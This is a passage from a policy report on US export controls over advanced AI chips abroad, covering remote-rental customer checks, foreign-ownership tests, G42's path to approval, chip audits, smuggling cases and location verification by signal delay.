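Guards, walls and air defenses protect chips from theft and destruction, but they don't control who rents them. A company barred from buying advanced chips can rent them in another country and download the model it trains on them. A host state could therefore account for every chip on its territory and still be supplying computing power to a company that the United States wants to cut off.

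The Shanghai startup INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips this way in Indonesia. It rented 32 server systems under a contract worth as much as $100 million, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so a supplier that asked who would use them might have learned the answer before shipping. When an operator finds such a customer after buying the chips, the supplier has no pending sale to prompt the question.

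### The steps of a check

In a know-your-customer check, the operator first establishes the customer's legal name, place of registration and address, and compares them with US lists of restricted parties. Warning signs in BIS's May 2025 guidance on diversion include an address at or near that of a company on these lists, and a buyer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) summarizes the guidance.

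The operator then traces the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent company, since a Chinese group can set up a subsidiary almost anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) mentions Singapore and the UAE as examples. A parent in Hong Kong counts as Chinese under US export rules.

The customer's purpose is harder to establish. BIS recommends that the operator ask for a signed statement of how the customer will use the chips. But the operator usually cannot see the customer's data, so it may have no direct way to confirm the statement.

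The operator can calculate the maximum size of the job from its own records. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

5,000 × 989 trillion × 7.8 million ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Even with 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, the customer could not reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Framework began to control a model. The operator can be sure of this without looking at the customer's files.

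After these steps the operator accepts the customer, refuses it or asks BIS for a license. It may also want to report a suspicious customer, but the law on reporting is less settled. In June 2026 two members of the US House, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said the bill would give American companies "legal clarity", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). His remark suggests that some companies are unsure what they may disclose. An operator in Abu Dhabi would also have to check whether Emirati law allows it to tell a foreign government about its customers.

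One check at the start of a contract is not enough, because a Chinese company may later buy the customer, or the customer may ask for ten times as many chips. Under the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security required validated end users to keep checking their customers, log how they used the systems and keep the records for five years.

### The framework's limits on training

The Diffusion Framework addressed remote rental mainly through the models that customers might train. AGORA reproduces the framework's warning sign about training controlled models for customers from outside the 18 partner countries. Under it, the rental company had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model's weights. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. If it did neither and the customer exported the weights illegally, BIS could accuse the company of aiding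 the violation.

A company that sees a warning sign only has to ask questions. The certification by buyers in partner countries and the conditions for validated end users were stricter, since both barred such rentals without BIS's permission. A validated end user that broke this condition could lose its status.

These limits did not single out China. They applied equally to Emirati and Chinese developers that wanted to train a controlled model, but a Chinese company could train a smaller model without facing them.

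BIS also allowed inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or do other work. Validated end users could rent out chips for inference and sell access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send requests to a model without handling its weights. BIS promised not to prohibit this abroad unless it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. This promise protected foreign data centers from losing ordinary business to American ones.

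The operator still had to deny access to Chinese military and intelligence bodies and to anyone using the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression. Because inference was otherwise unrestricted, these bans depended heavily on the customer check. A military contractor that already had a capable model could use it to analyze satellite images without training another, and its work might look to the operator like any other company's.

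### How the rules moved toward inference

Instead of those limits, BIS's May 2025 guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies relied on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters and Americans who supported such training first had to find out whether the model was for a company located or headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. If it was, they had to find out whether anyone would use the model for those weapons or for military intelligence.

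Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would therefore have been a warning sign, but would not necessarily have required a license. But an exporter could not protect itself by choosing not to find out. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can treat a failure to investigate as an aggravating factor when it penalizes a company.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China set more specific terms. To have an application considered case by case, an exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote customers that are located in, or have a parent in, China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorization.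 The buyer must also keep military users and blacklisted companies from remotely using any algorithm trained on the chips.

The buyer's facility must manage and limit rental for inference as well as training, which goes further than the Diffusion Framework did. But these terms apply only to chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 that are exported from the United States to China and Macau. A data center in the Gulf does not have to submit a customer list under this rule, even if it rents newer chips to the same Chinese companies.

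BIS closed much of that gap in November 2026 with its limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese companies. The limit covers inference as well as training, and it includes access through an intermediary, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by having a broker sign the contract. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for these companies. A Gulf developer that trains a model for a Chinese client may therefore fall under it, even if the client never logs in.

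The November rule requires suppliers to help check who uses the chips. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the data center that it will need one if it later exceeds the limit. The supplier must also ask about the data center's customers, and BIS expects it to keep records of the data center's checks. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review. Companies that rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems must report this to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

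### The bill on remote access

Congress has not settled whether BIS had the power to do this. The 2018 law behind US export controls does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The senators' bill would give BIS clear authority over remote access, but BIS would still have to write the rules. The House passed its version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

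The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in November WilmerHale still described it as proposed. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Under a narrow definition, a barred customer could look for a kind of service the law does not mention.

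### A Singapore subsidiary in a Gulf data center

Suppose a company registered in Singapore, with a parent in Shenzhen, rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days in an Abu Dhabi data center. The data center holds 100,000 H100s, so the company uses 5 percent of them. Its share amounts to about 79 million TPP, more than six times BIS's limit.

| Rule | Effect on the rental | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters-based requirement of 2023 | The subsidiary could not buy the chips without a license, but even under BIS's new reading the rental is covered only above half of the data center's computing power | The exporter |
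| Diffusion Framework, if BIS had enforced it | None, because the job is too small to train a controlled model | The operator |
| May 2025 guidance | A warning sign if the customer trains a model; a license if there is knowledge of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use | The exporter and any American supporting the training |
| January 2026 rule | None, because the chips did not go to China or Macau | No one |
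| November 2026 rule | A license, for training or inference, unless the recommender exemption applies | The operator, and the supplier at its next shipment |

Only the November rule clearly covers this customer, and only the operator is well placed to notice. Emirati customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and the Singapore authorities see a local company paying a foreign bill. The chip supplier will ask about customers when the operator next orders chips, but that could be months after the rental has ended.

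A small change, such as renting only 700 H100s, would keep the customer below the rule's limit. Even at peak speed, chips totaling the full 12 million TPP would need about five months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>, so one such rental is of little use for training a leading model. But the customer could rent 700 chips from each of eight operators, 5,600 in total. If it connected them for a single job, BIS might count them as linked data centers, which share computing resources or workloads, though each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

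The founders could also move the company's headquarters to Singapore and own it directly, so that it has no Chinese parent. According to National Law Review, the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day reads it as also covering companies owned or controlled by individuals in China or another arms-embargoed country. In its summary of the rule, BIS uses the narrower headquarters test for the license requirement but tells data centers to check for direct or indirect ownership and control. An operator that finds a company has Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent would be wise to ask BIS before signing.

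### Privacy, shell companies and competitors

Customers have good reason to resist these checks. A bank may not want a data-center operator to know what it is developing, let alone the operator's American chip supplier, which may also do business with the bank's rivals. Much of the check can avoid this problem, because the operator can verify ownership and count rented chips without learning what a job contains. The operator could also share its findings on ownership with the supplier and withhold commercial details, if the supplier accepts this as enough. Purpose is harder to check, because an operator relying on the recommender exemption has to know something about what the customer is running. It may have to choose between trusting a signed statement and inspecting the work.

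Shell companies are a more serious weakness. A customer can present a real registration certificate, a local director and a false account of its owners. BIS's broad definition of knowledge helps against operators who ignore obvious clues, and treating a refusal to answer as a warning sign helps against customers who say nothing, but neither does much against a convincing lie. Site visits and outside auditors, both of which BIS recommends, make the lie harder to keep up, but they work better for a company with an office and engineers than for one that exists mainly to sign contracts. A modest limit on computing power also helps, because a shell company small enough to escape attention will find it harder to explain why it needs thousands of chips.

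Operators also fear that strict checks will send customers to laxer competitors. The November rule partly addresses this by applying the same limit to data centers in every foreign country. An operator that ignores the rule risks losing future chips. That threat is strong for a company that plans to expand, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs or uses Chinese chips. BIS wrote the rule for data centers overseas, so a Gulf operator could fairly ask whether a customer it turns away may rent the same chips in the United States.

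Private rules don't set an equal standard either. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If that share is measured in chips, Nvidia's term would allow a data center with 100,000 H100s to rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, more than 60 times what BIS allows without a license.

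China objects to the restriction itself. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in the country's technology cooperation with others and promised "necessary measures" in response. Washington can reply that it is attaching conditions to its own technology, but that argument may not protect a host state that trades heavily with both countries from China's response.

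### What only the host state can supply

A host state can require any company that rents a large amount of computing power to disclose its real owners, give a regulator the power to demand documents, and punish false statements. A data-center operator can ask a customer who owns it but cannot compel a truthful answer. The state can also pass a law allowing operators to share the results of ownership checks with suppliers and foreign governments, so that operators need not choose between following US export rules and following local privacy law.

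Only a public authority could easily detect a customer who rents 700 chips at each of eight data centers, because competing operators have little reason to share their customer lists. If each operator had to report its large rentals to a regulator, the regulator could add them up. A duty on every operator in the country, whatever chips it uses, would also prevent local competitors from offering laxer checks.

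Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures could help the government find undeclared chips, but they do not identify the customers using the chips.

A register of companies and their owners would help the operator check what customers say, but a host state's register mainly covers companies formed there. In the Abu Dhabi example, the useful records are in Singapore and Shenzhen. The UAE could require a foreign company to produce certified ownership records before renting many chips, and could ask Singapore to confirm them. It is unlikely to get the same help from China.

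Writing the check into local law also creates a diplomatic problem for the host state. An operator in Abu Dhabi can now cite American rules when it refuses a Chinese customer. If the UAE adopts the same restriction as its own law, the Emirati government will have to defend it to Beijing.

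## Foreign ownership and control of data-center operators

A Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips in Abu Dhabi could instead seek influence over a data-center operator there by buying shares, lending money or helping to choose a director. The operator's managers decide who enters the server hall, which customers to accept and what to report to the US government. Guards and customer checks therefore offer little protection if the managers answer to an owner who wants to get around them.

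### The test for foreign influence

The US government's test for foreign control of companies comes from defense contracting. Before an American company can handle classified information, officials check whether it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over the choice of a single director, and no fixed percentage of ownership determines whether a company is under FOCI.

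Officials weigh eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against US targets
- any penalties against the company for transferring technology without permission
- the company's record of complying with US laws and contracts
- the sensitivity of the information it would handle
- the source and extent of the foreign influence, including whether the foreign stake is a majority and which parent companies hold it
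- security agreements between the governments concerned
- ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company

A company under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) can still qualify if it accepts a remedy. If the foreign shareholder is too small to elect a director, a board resolution excluding the shareholder from classified work may be enough. If a foreign interest owns or controls the company, a special security agreement can limit that interest to a minority of the board seats. The strictest remedies are the proxy agreement and the voting trust. According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, these can cancel out even a foreign government's control. Under both, American citizens approved by the US government cast the foreign owner's votes. The owner remains a beneficiary and may keep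 a veto over a few major decisions, such as a merger.

BIS borrowed the test for its 2025 guidelines for validated end users but looked only for influence from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. An operator wholly owned by the Emirati state could have passed. BIS also added counterintelligence concerns about the operator's managers and owners, and the operator's financial health, which matters because a company short of cash is easier for a lender to influence.

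The guidelines cite the factors from the defense rules but not the remedies. Read literally, they would have excluded an operator with a large Chinese shareholder even if American proxies held that shareholder's voting rights. BIS might have been more flexible in practice, but it withdrew the framework before any case tested this.

### The framework's limits on Chinese ties

The Bureau of Industry and Security also required that an operator, its parents and its subsidiaries have no ties to military or military-intelligence users, as defined in the export regulations. Such ties included research agreements and joint activities, and the ban extended to employees in their professional capacities. One subsidiary's research project with a Chinese military laboratory could therefore have disqualified the whole group.

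The group also had to follow US limits on investment in China as if it were American. These Treasury rules prohibit some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and require investors to report others. For Humain to qualify, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund that owns 51 percent of it would apparently have had to apply these rules to its entire portfolio. A fund with only a minority stake in the operator would probably not have had to do so. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that two Emirati state funds, ADIA and Mubadala (a G42 investor), still invest in China.

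The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on equipment that US telecom regulators list as a security risk. A supplier that maintains a network can often reach it remotely, and a hostile government could use that access. The requirement applied to the operator's group, not the host country. Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, according to Park, but that alone would not have counted against Humain.

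BIS required operators to report joint ventures with Chinese companies, all Chinese shareholdings in the operator and Chinese loans to it, even where it did not prohibit them. The only exemption was for investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, so a stake of 0.002 percent in a company worth $50 billion would have reached the threshold. BIS also added together the stakes of connected investors and of Chinese government bodies, so that Beijing could not stay below the threshold by dividing its holding.

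The exemption applied only to operators whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. A privately held Emirati company, which would know its shareholders, would have had to report every Chinese stake, however small. A listed operator would have struggled to comply fully with that requirement because listed companies often don't know all their shareholders. Investors in the United States, for example, generally have to disclose a holding only at 5 percent.

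The July 2026 rule for the UAE has no comparable limits. BIS's headquarters-based control depends only on where the operator and its ultimate parent are based, so a Chinese company could own 30 percent of an Emirati operator without triggering it. BIS may have restricted such stakes in the unpublished conditions it attached to G42's 2025 approval.

### How G42 broke with China

G42 began cutting its Chinese ties more than a year before BIS published the framework. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei had supplied the company with servers and other data-center equipment. G42 also owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI Genomics, and worked with Chinese companies on AI research. US officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence that China might be using the relationship to spy on the United States. They also feared that advanced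 AI technology and Americans' genetic data could leak through the company.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, replied that the company had always handled data carefully. But in December 2023 he announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times. The choice also made commercial sense because Xiao did not regard the Chinese companies as leaders in AI.

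Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal, and it gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. According to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, G42's holding in ByteDance also ended in 2024.

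G42 did not receive chips immediately after taking these steps. When BIS left it out of the first licenses for the UAE in October 2025, a G42 spokesperson argued that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 received limited approval a month later.

In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that to the best of his knowledge G42 had severed its ties to China, and that the government had checked thoroughly. If he was right, G42 had already met the aim of the framework's limits on Chinese influence. Five months later, BIS added a condition about American nationality.

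### The US-company clause

In its explanation of the July rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they must apply again to keep their approval. The regulation itself does not include this condition. Under a note to the regulation in the Federal Register, the approval expires automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

Under the note, the approval ends even if the companies become American, unless BIS gives notice. BIS could also extend it without any change of ownership. Egan and colleagues, by contrast, summarize the rule as ending the approval if the companies do not become American. If G42 applies again, an answer can take up to 35 days even if officials meet their deadlines, so G42 would have to apply by March 2 to be sure of an answer before the approval expires.

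BIS has not defined "U.S. company". Specialists in export controls told EnterpriseAM in November that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Park and the specialists suggested several meanings, with very different consequences for control:

| Possible meaning | What G42 would have to do | Who would control the company |
|---|---|---|
| American registration | Incorporate in a US state | Its present owners |
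| American headquarters | Move its head office to the United States | Its present owners, through managers in the United States |
| American ownership | Sell a majority of its shares or accept a US parent company | American investors |
| A protected division | Put its most sensitive operations under a separate board and US control | Americans for that division, the present owners for the rest |

BIS's other wording gives some support to a headquarters test. It calls the eight approved American companies "U.S.-headquartered" in the same rule, and its control on Chinese buyers also depends on headquarters. If BIS also counts the parent, G42 could not meet the condition by opening a head office in New York under an Emirati holding company. Registration alone would be the cheapest option but would barely change who could give orders in Abu Dhabi.

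Press reports suggest that Emirati officials expect to have to sell. In July, people familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the officials had indicated G42 would become a US company with mostly American investors. In September, Bloomberg described exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. According to TNW, the options included a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on the talks, and in November it told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

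Park thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek renewal than to restructure the company. Renewal would preserve Emirati control, but lenders would still have to trust that Washington will keep approving chips for a campus that takes many years to build. TNW argues that American ownership is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. That is probably too strong, because BIS approved even the eight American companies by a regulation it can amend.

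### Why ministries qualify and state-owned companies do not

The July rule also distinguishes between approved Emirati government agencies and excluded Emirati state-owned corporations. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

BIS probably excluded state-owned corporations from its approval of the Emirati government because of their commercial ties. The government's influence is unlikely to have been the main concern, since BIS approved the government itself. A ministry mostly uses computers for its own work, and Washington can raise a breach directly with the government. A state-owned corporation may have Chinese lenders, suppliers and joint-venture partners, and may want to rent out spare computing power. The government could also sell part of the corporation to a Chinese investor after BIS had approved it. A blanket approval would have covered many companies that BIS had never examined,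 whereas now each has to apply.

But agencies can have Chinese suppliers too, and BIS did not require them to remove any equipment. Security services are also more likely than an oil company to use AI for surveillance, and BIS's 2025 guidelines had barred operators from supporting arbitrary or unlawful surveillance. The exclusion does benefit the United States commercially, because a state-owned company that cannot easily import chips has more reason to rent computing power from Microsoft or another approved American company.

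### Keeping China out or bringing American owners in

BIS designed the 2025 foreign-ownership test to keep out a rival's influence, and an Emirati company could pass it while remaining Emirati. But if "U.S. company" in the 2026 clause means one with American owners, the clause would transfer control to American firms, and G42 could comply only by giving up Emirati control.

A Chinese shareholder or lender with enough influence over a data-center operator could persuade its managers to accept a disguised customer or admit a particular technician, without any need to break in. Limits on Chinese stakes and equipment close some of these routes, but Chinese intelligence can still recruit an employee of a company that has no Chinese shareholders.

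The case for American ownership rests on a different danger, that the host state itself might misuse the data center. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and could order it to hand over a customer's data or an American developer's model weights. American owners would not also hold office in the Emirati government, and US courts could more easily compel them to produce records or punish them for a breach. But American ownership could not stop the Emirati government from seizing the machines.

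The ownership clause looks more like a term for one company than a general security rule. BIS approved the UAE's ministries and armed forces with no end date. In November 2025, it also approved Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain for the same number of chips as G42 without publishing any ownership condition. These decisions would be hard to explain if Washington's main concern were control by a foreign government.

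EnterpriseAM reports other explanations. Washington may want a date on which it can withdraw the approval if American technology reaches China, or a concession it can offer in negotiations over the $1.4 trillion of investment the UAE has promised. It may also want a share of the company. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and President Trump has since privately raised the idea of taking a stake in Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

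Because BIS has not defined the condition, it has wide discretion to enforce or waive it. That discretion will attract suspicion while Sheikh Tahnoon is a business partner of the president's family. In the Senate Banking Committee's *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*, Democratic staff counted at least ten policy actions that had benefited the UAE since Tahnoon and other investors bought into the family's cryptocurrency company. If BIS published a definition of "U.S. company," it would be easier to recognize when a decision was a favor.

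The UAE objects to American ownership because it would lose control of its leading technology company, G42. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over the systems they run on its computers. US investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch. Customers who accept American jurisdiction can already rent from Microsoft.

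G42's independence is already limited because it depends on American chips and Microsoft has a seat on its board. Washington can slow G42's growth by refusing to supply more chips, but this is a weaker power than ownership, since an American owner could replace the management.

The remedies used in defense contracting offer a possible compromise. G42 could put its American chips in a separate company whose American directors control access to the machines, while its Emirati owners keep the profits and the rest of the business. The defense rules would not fit an Abu Dhabi campus neatly, because they generally forbid a company to share premises with its foreign parent and require it to separate its communications from the parent's. The UAE would still lose day-to-day control of its most advanced computers, though not of the rest of G42.

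The UAE has some means of resisting a full sale. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake have invested in G42 and would lose money if its chip supply stopped, and both have influence in Washington. The UAE also has stakes in leading American AI developers, so a dispute over G42 could affect the companies that Washington most wants to succeed.

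## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

The US government will want to know whether the chips it approved for G42 are still in Abu Dhabi, whoever ends up owning the company. A server full of AI chips fits in a van, and the loss of a few hundred chips from a data center with 100,000 would not be visible from outside, so someone has to check the chips in the building against the records.

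### Who could notice a missing chip

| Stage | Who could notice a loss | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | The supplier, the carrier and the operator, by comparing what left with what arrived | A buyer involved in the diversion will report that everything arrived |
| Storage before installation | The operator | Chips in boxes draw no power and send no signals |
| Operation | The operator, US officials on a visit, and the chip maker if its software runs on the servers | Visits are rare, and the operator controls the servers |
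| Resale or relocation | The operator, and customs if the chips cross a border | A sale within the country leaves no customs record |
| Disposal | The operator and the recycler | The operator can write off a working chip as broken |

Every stage involves the operator, so a dishonest operator can defeat most of these checks. The power company can provide a rough independent check. Ansari points out that data centers already have electricity meters, whose readings give an approximate measure of the computing inside. But if 1,000 of the 27,000 chips in Humain's planned 84 MW project disappeared, demand would fall by only about 3 MW, or less than 4 percent, which could be mistaken for a week of lighter use.

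### Counts, audits and visits

Under the Diffusion Framework, validated end users had to report the number of chips at each site to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every February 1 and August 1. They had to list the chips they had bought, received permission to export, transferred and installed, and explain any that had been lost, damaged, relocated or resold or had failed. BIS could then have checked these figures against the suppliers' sales records. However, a chip removed on February 2 might not have been reported missing until August, unless the operator noticed a theft and reported it sooner.

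Read literally, the clause on installed chips left out every site in the middle group of countries, including the UAE. The omission was probably a drafting error, because a second clause, on total computing power, did cover those countries.

The yearly outside audit covered the security standards but not the chip count. The assessor had to have already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High, which must have reduced the number of eligible assessors. BIS relied on the operator's own report for the chip count, backed by its right to inspect the site and five years of records. Operators also had to tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement.

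The November 2026 repeal removed all of these requirements along with the VEU program, so BIS no longer has a published rule requiring foreign operators in general to count their chips. Some reporting requirements remain. G42 and Humain accepted reporting conditions with their 2025 approvals, and Pietsch reported that BIS would monitor their compliance. For the five countries that BIS added to its license requirement in November, exporters must file reports if they use the exemption for American-owned companies.

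In an end-use check, US officials visit the recipient to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. BIS's export control officer in the UAE can do this without a long trip. But counting 100,000 chips at ten seconds each would take one person about 35 working days.

A random sample is much quicker. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing and the inspectors ask to see 300, chosen from the supplier's list of serial numbers. The chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is:

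1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent

If only 100 chips are missing, the chance of detection falls to about 26 percent. The method also fails if the operator chooses which racks to show, or if inspectors read a label on the case instead of the identity stored in the chip. A successful visit proves only that the chips were there that day.

### What is known about diversion

Estimates of smuggling are weak because the cases that come to light are the ones that failed. One approach is to count how many of the world's chips have a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

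Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that do not publish their purchases, so the range indicates how much smuggling could stay hidden but is weak evidence of how much takes place. Locating chips is even harder than identifying their owners. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

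Other evidence comes from investigators and prosecutors. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to a congressional release carried in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025 it had brought a similar case over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. The charges are still accusations, and Rounds's office did not name those reports there.

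In October 2026, Nvidia said the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

A smuggling network can matter militarily even if it accounts for very little of Nvidia's sales. If a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, about 0.1% of the world's stock. But 25,000 H100s in one cluster, running at peak speed, could reach the Diffusion Framework's threshold for a controlled model in about 47 days.

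### The Megaspeed investigation

Deciding how to act on a suspicion can be the slowest part of a case. US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, in 2024 because they suspected it was sending restricted chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). US and Singaporean officials also inspected a Megaspeed site together and interviewed the company's chief executive.

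*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months on the Megaspeed case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the Justice Department then took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying it, and only after lawmakers and the treasury secretary complained publicly.

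Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and BIS has not formally found that the company diverted anything. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) stresses that the listing rests on a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies are or will become involved in diversion. One of the six is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

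The joint visit shows how much Washington depends on the host government. Singapore's police have the right to enter a private building there and search its records, but American officials do not. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that his country's investigation would continue, according to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

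### What Singapore and Malaysia have done in their own law

Singapore has also used its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Because the offense is lying to the supplier, Singapore can punish a smuggler without adopting the American list of forbidden buyers, a step that would be awkward for a country that trades heavily with China. But prosecutors need a false statement, so a fraud charge would not cover a buyer that truthfully imports chips and later rents them to a Chinese company.

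Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required companies to notify it and obtain a permit before they export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Customs officers can now stop a shipment that lacks the permit without having to judge whether it breaks US law.

The permit would be more useful combined with the disclosure of chip imports that the trade minister announced in November 2026. A government that knows how many chips entered the country and how many left legally can calculate how many should remain. It could then ask operators to account for them, as BIS once planned to do.

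Despite these efforts, BIS put both countries on its November list of places with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Perhaps the agency thought enforcement was too weak, or that too many chips flowed through the region for any local law to control. The summary of the rule does not explain how a government could get off the list.

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Counts and visits depend on people entering a building. Location verification instead uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

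maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A server in Abu Dhabi could show that a chip is not in China by timing the chip's reply to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond through air and about 200 through optical fiber. Because the signal has to go out and back, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, or 1,000 if the signal went by fiber. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi.

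It would not rule out Iran, whose coast is little more than 200 kilometers away. Doing so would require a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to compute it. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area, but not to a single building.

Slow equipment and roundabout cables make a chip seem farther away than it is, never closer, so a slow reply may be a false alarm. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but only if that chip sent it. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies as the main weakness. Someone who extracts the key can ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Abu Dhabi to answer in its place.

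Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before remote checks could withstand a determined government. Physical inspection could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none are removed. But the host would have to let foreign inspectors into the server hall, whereas remote checks reveal little more than a chip's approximate location.

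If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, it may also be hard to tell whether it is in China, in storage, or broken. Even a chip in an approved location may be used by a customer who isn't allowed to have access to it.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the bill in Congress

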